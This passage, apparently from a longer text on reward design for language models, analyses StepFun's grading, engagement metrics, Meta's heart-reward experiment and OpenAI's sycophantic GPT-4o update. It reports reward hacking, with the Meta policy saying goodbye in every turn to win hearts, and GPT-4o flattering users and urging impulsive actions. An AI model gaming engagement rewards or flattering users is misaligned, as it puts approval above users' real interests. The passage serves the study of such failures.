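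When the task is to locate something in an image, a program measures how far the model's answer is from the correct position. For most other verifiable tasks, the language model GPT-OSS-120B compares the response with a reference answer. It can recognise equivalent formulas that are written differently. It also penalises responses that reach the right answer through flawed or unsupported reasoning, so the face-mask solution should lose reward. StepFun thus tries to discourage errors in the reasoning trace by using a single verdict on the whole response.

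This makes "verifiable" a looser term than it is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. StepFun kept a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B agreed on it in four separate checks. Four matching verdicts show that the model is consistent, but it could make the same mistake four times. StepFun also had the policy attempt each problem 24 times and dropped the problems it always failed or always solved.

For open-ended requests, a generative judge compares each response with one from a stronger model, reasons about the difference and gives a graded score. Other models set the reward to zero if the response contains a fabricated reference or link, and lower it for unjustified certainty or an answer in the wrong language. Line three of the job reply ("take the offer") could incur the penalty for unjustified certainty, even though nobody scores that line separately.

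| Developer and aim | What supplies the reward | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, mathematics and programming | Answer matching or program tests, plus a format check | The result and the layout |
| DeepSeek, helpfulness | A preference model trained on another model's comparisons | The final summary |
| DeepSeek, harmlessness | A model trained on safe and unsafe examples | The reasoning and the summary |
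| StepFun, locating objects | A program that measures distance or overlap | The final position |
| StepFun, other tasks with a reference | A language model that compares answers and checks the reasoning | The whole attempt |
| StepFun, open-ended requests | A generative judge, plus penalties | The whole response |

Neither company gives separate rewards to individual lines of reasoning. StepFun trains with PPO, however, which can in principle assign different credit to different lines. With StepFun's settings and a single reward $R$ at the end, the advantage at point $t$ is

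$$\hat A_t = R - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value function's prediction before the next piece of text. Suppose it predicts 0.8 before each of the baker's first three lines and 0.3 before the fourth. The wrong final answer gives advantages of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.3, so the faulty third line gets no more blame than the two correct lines before it. This evens out over many attempts. If the prediction of 0.8 is accurate, the opening lines also appear in four successful attempts for every failure and earn +0.2 each time, which cancels the −0.8.

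StepFun, like DeepSeek, gave preference training a limited role. Its first stage ran for 600 iterations on verifiable tasks, with 512 prompts per iteration and 16 attempts per prompt, for a total of about 4.9 million attempts. The preference stage ran for 300 iterations with eight attempts per prompt, for a total of about 1.2 million. Training then returned to verifiable tasks for another 500 iterations.

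StepFun's finished model scored higher than Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model of similar size from another developer, on Arena-Hard-V2 (58.6% against 47.3%) but lower on the medical benchmark HealthBench (44.7% against 47.5%). The two models also differ in training data and much else, so these scores show only that StepFun's recipe can produce a competitive model.

### Engagement can be counted exactly

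The clear-steps rule groups engagement with helpfulness as aims for a preference model. But a program can count engagement exactly from a company's logs, which record how long a session lasted, whether the user came back the next day and which replies got a thumbs-up. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, such a metric is reliable but not complete, because it doesn't measure whether the user was better off.

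Suppose one person asks about leaving their job, gets a clear answer and goes to talk to their manager. Another asks every evening for a week, feels reassured each time and never decides. The second person accounts for seven sessions and perhaps seven thumbs-up. These counts are accurate, but a policy trained to raise them would learn to make more users behave like the second person.

These counts also exist only for replies that users have seen. Best-of-N and GRPO need scores for several replies to the same prompt, but a user normally sees just one, so developers train a reward model to predict the user's reaction. The policy can exploit that model's errors and the difference between how users react to a reply and how much it benefits them. More data would reduce the errors but not that difference.

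### Training for hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand received one.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. The label was 1 if the reply had received a heart and 0 otherwise, and the loss was the same cross-entropy used for outcome reward models. They set the share of positive examples at 10%. Most of the zeros are weak evidence about quality, since satisfied users usually don't react.

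The resulting model predicted users' overall behaviour well. For ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn Love reactions, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users. The scores might not stay accurate for a policy trained to raise them, since Gao and colleagues found that learned rewards fail under that kind of training.

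Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on the predicted heart. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Unlike most developer reports, this one includes a controlled comparison, but of reward weights rather than of step-level and whole-response rewards.

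| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | Usual rate | About half | About half |

The 28% increase at the highest weight is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval assumes the prompts are independent, but one person may send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

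The version with 28% more hearts lost 16% on the helpfulness score, and both versions trained for hearts lost some safety, although the paper's introduction describes the gain of up to 28% as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The heart model also tended to score justified refusals low, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

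### A polite way to end the conversation

Users often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so in every turn, even when a user had typed gibberish. It could reply to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but at the lower weight the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had fallen by half. In one of their examples, a user says their day is going badly. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one ends with encouragement and a list of resources. A policy with this tendency would be unlikely to ask the person with the job offer how long their savings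 would last. *CollabLLM* rewards that kind of question when it leads to a better conversation.

Response length changed by no more than 2%. The researchers had checked that the heart model didn't strongly favour long or short replies, which seems to have kept length stable, but the policy learned a different shortcut. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. This would work like the gate for essential criteria in rubric rewards.

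Measures of engagement can also conflict. Saying goodbye earns hearts but probably shortens the session, while asking a follow-up question may extend the session but lose a heart. Training the same starting model for session length might therefore produce the opposite behaviour. A company could measure session length just as exactly as it measures hearts.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with later use. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts may not have caused this, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return. The strongest version raised the share of replies with hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts did cause people to return, the odds would rise by about 0.02%. The published test measured hearts,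 and the researchers leave training for retention or trust to future work.

The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People in these conversations may be particularly responsive to warmth, and their immediate reactions may be a poor guide to what is good for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

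OpenAI gave its explanation in two statements. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, and had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison welcomed the longer second statement in a blog post of the same name, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and said he had found the first "relatively thin".

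In that second statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had helped limit sycophancy. OpenAI also named changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors, so the episode can't show how much harm the thumbs ratings would have done alone.

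The tests before release gave conflicting results. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, offline evaluations did not detect the problem. Testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". Users in the A/B tests responded well, which persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

The favourable A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked. If users enjoy flattery, it will raise both the ratings used in training and the ratings collected in a trial. The trial results could show that the policy had learned to please users, but not whether this was good for them. Meta's heart model has the same limit when used to test new releases, because it predicts how users would react in an A/B test. The testers' unease was the only evidence here that didn't depend on users' approval,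 and OpenAI gave it less weight than the A/B results.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised users more control over the model's behaviour. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company's acknowledgement that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI said this use would become a more important part of its safety work.

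### Would judging each turn have helped?

OpenAI and Meta both had user feedback on individual replies, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, and both saw their models learn to please users at the expense of other aims. Scoring each sentence from the same reactions would not have solved this, because it would only have identified more precisely which sentences users liked.

Much of the behaviour that OpenAI describes is visible within one reply. If someone writes in anger about their manager and the model tells them to resign tomorrow, a reader told to look for impulsive advice can object at once, judging the reply as a whole. The testers seem to have needed better guidance on what to look for more than they needed to judge smaller pieces of text. The primary reward signal had apparently limited sycophancy before the update reduced that signal's influence, which supports this reading.

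Other harms build up gradually. A reassuring reply may be reasonable by itself and still be part of a bad pattern in which the user stops asking anyone else for advice. Someone who reads each turn without the earlier conversations could approve every turn. OpenAI's first explanation, that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions develop over time, fits this kind of harm.

Weighting long-term satisfaction might catch some of these cases, because a person who resigned on impulse may later rate the advice badly. But it also brings back the incentive Uesato and colleagues warned about, to manipulate users. For example, a user who has come to rely on the chatbot every evening may report high satisfaction for months.

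Under *MONA*, an overseer would instead have to forecast whether another week of reassurance would help the angry employee. The forecast could be wrong, but the policy couldn't improve its reward by changing what the user says on Friday.
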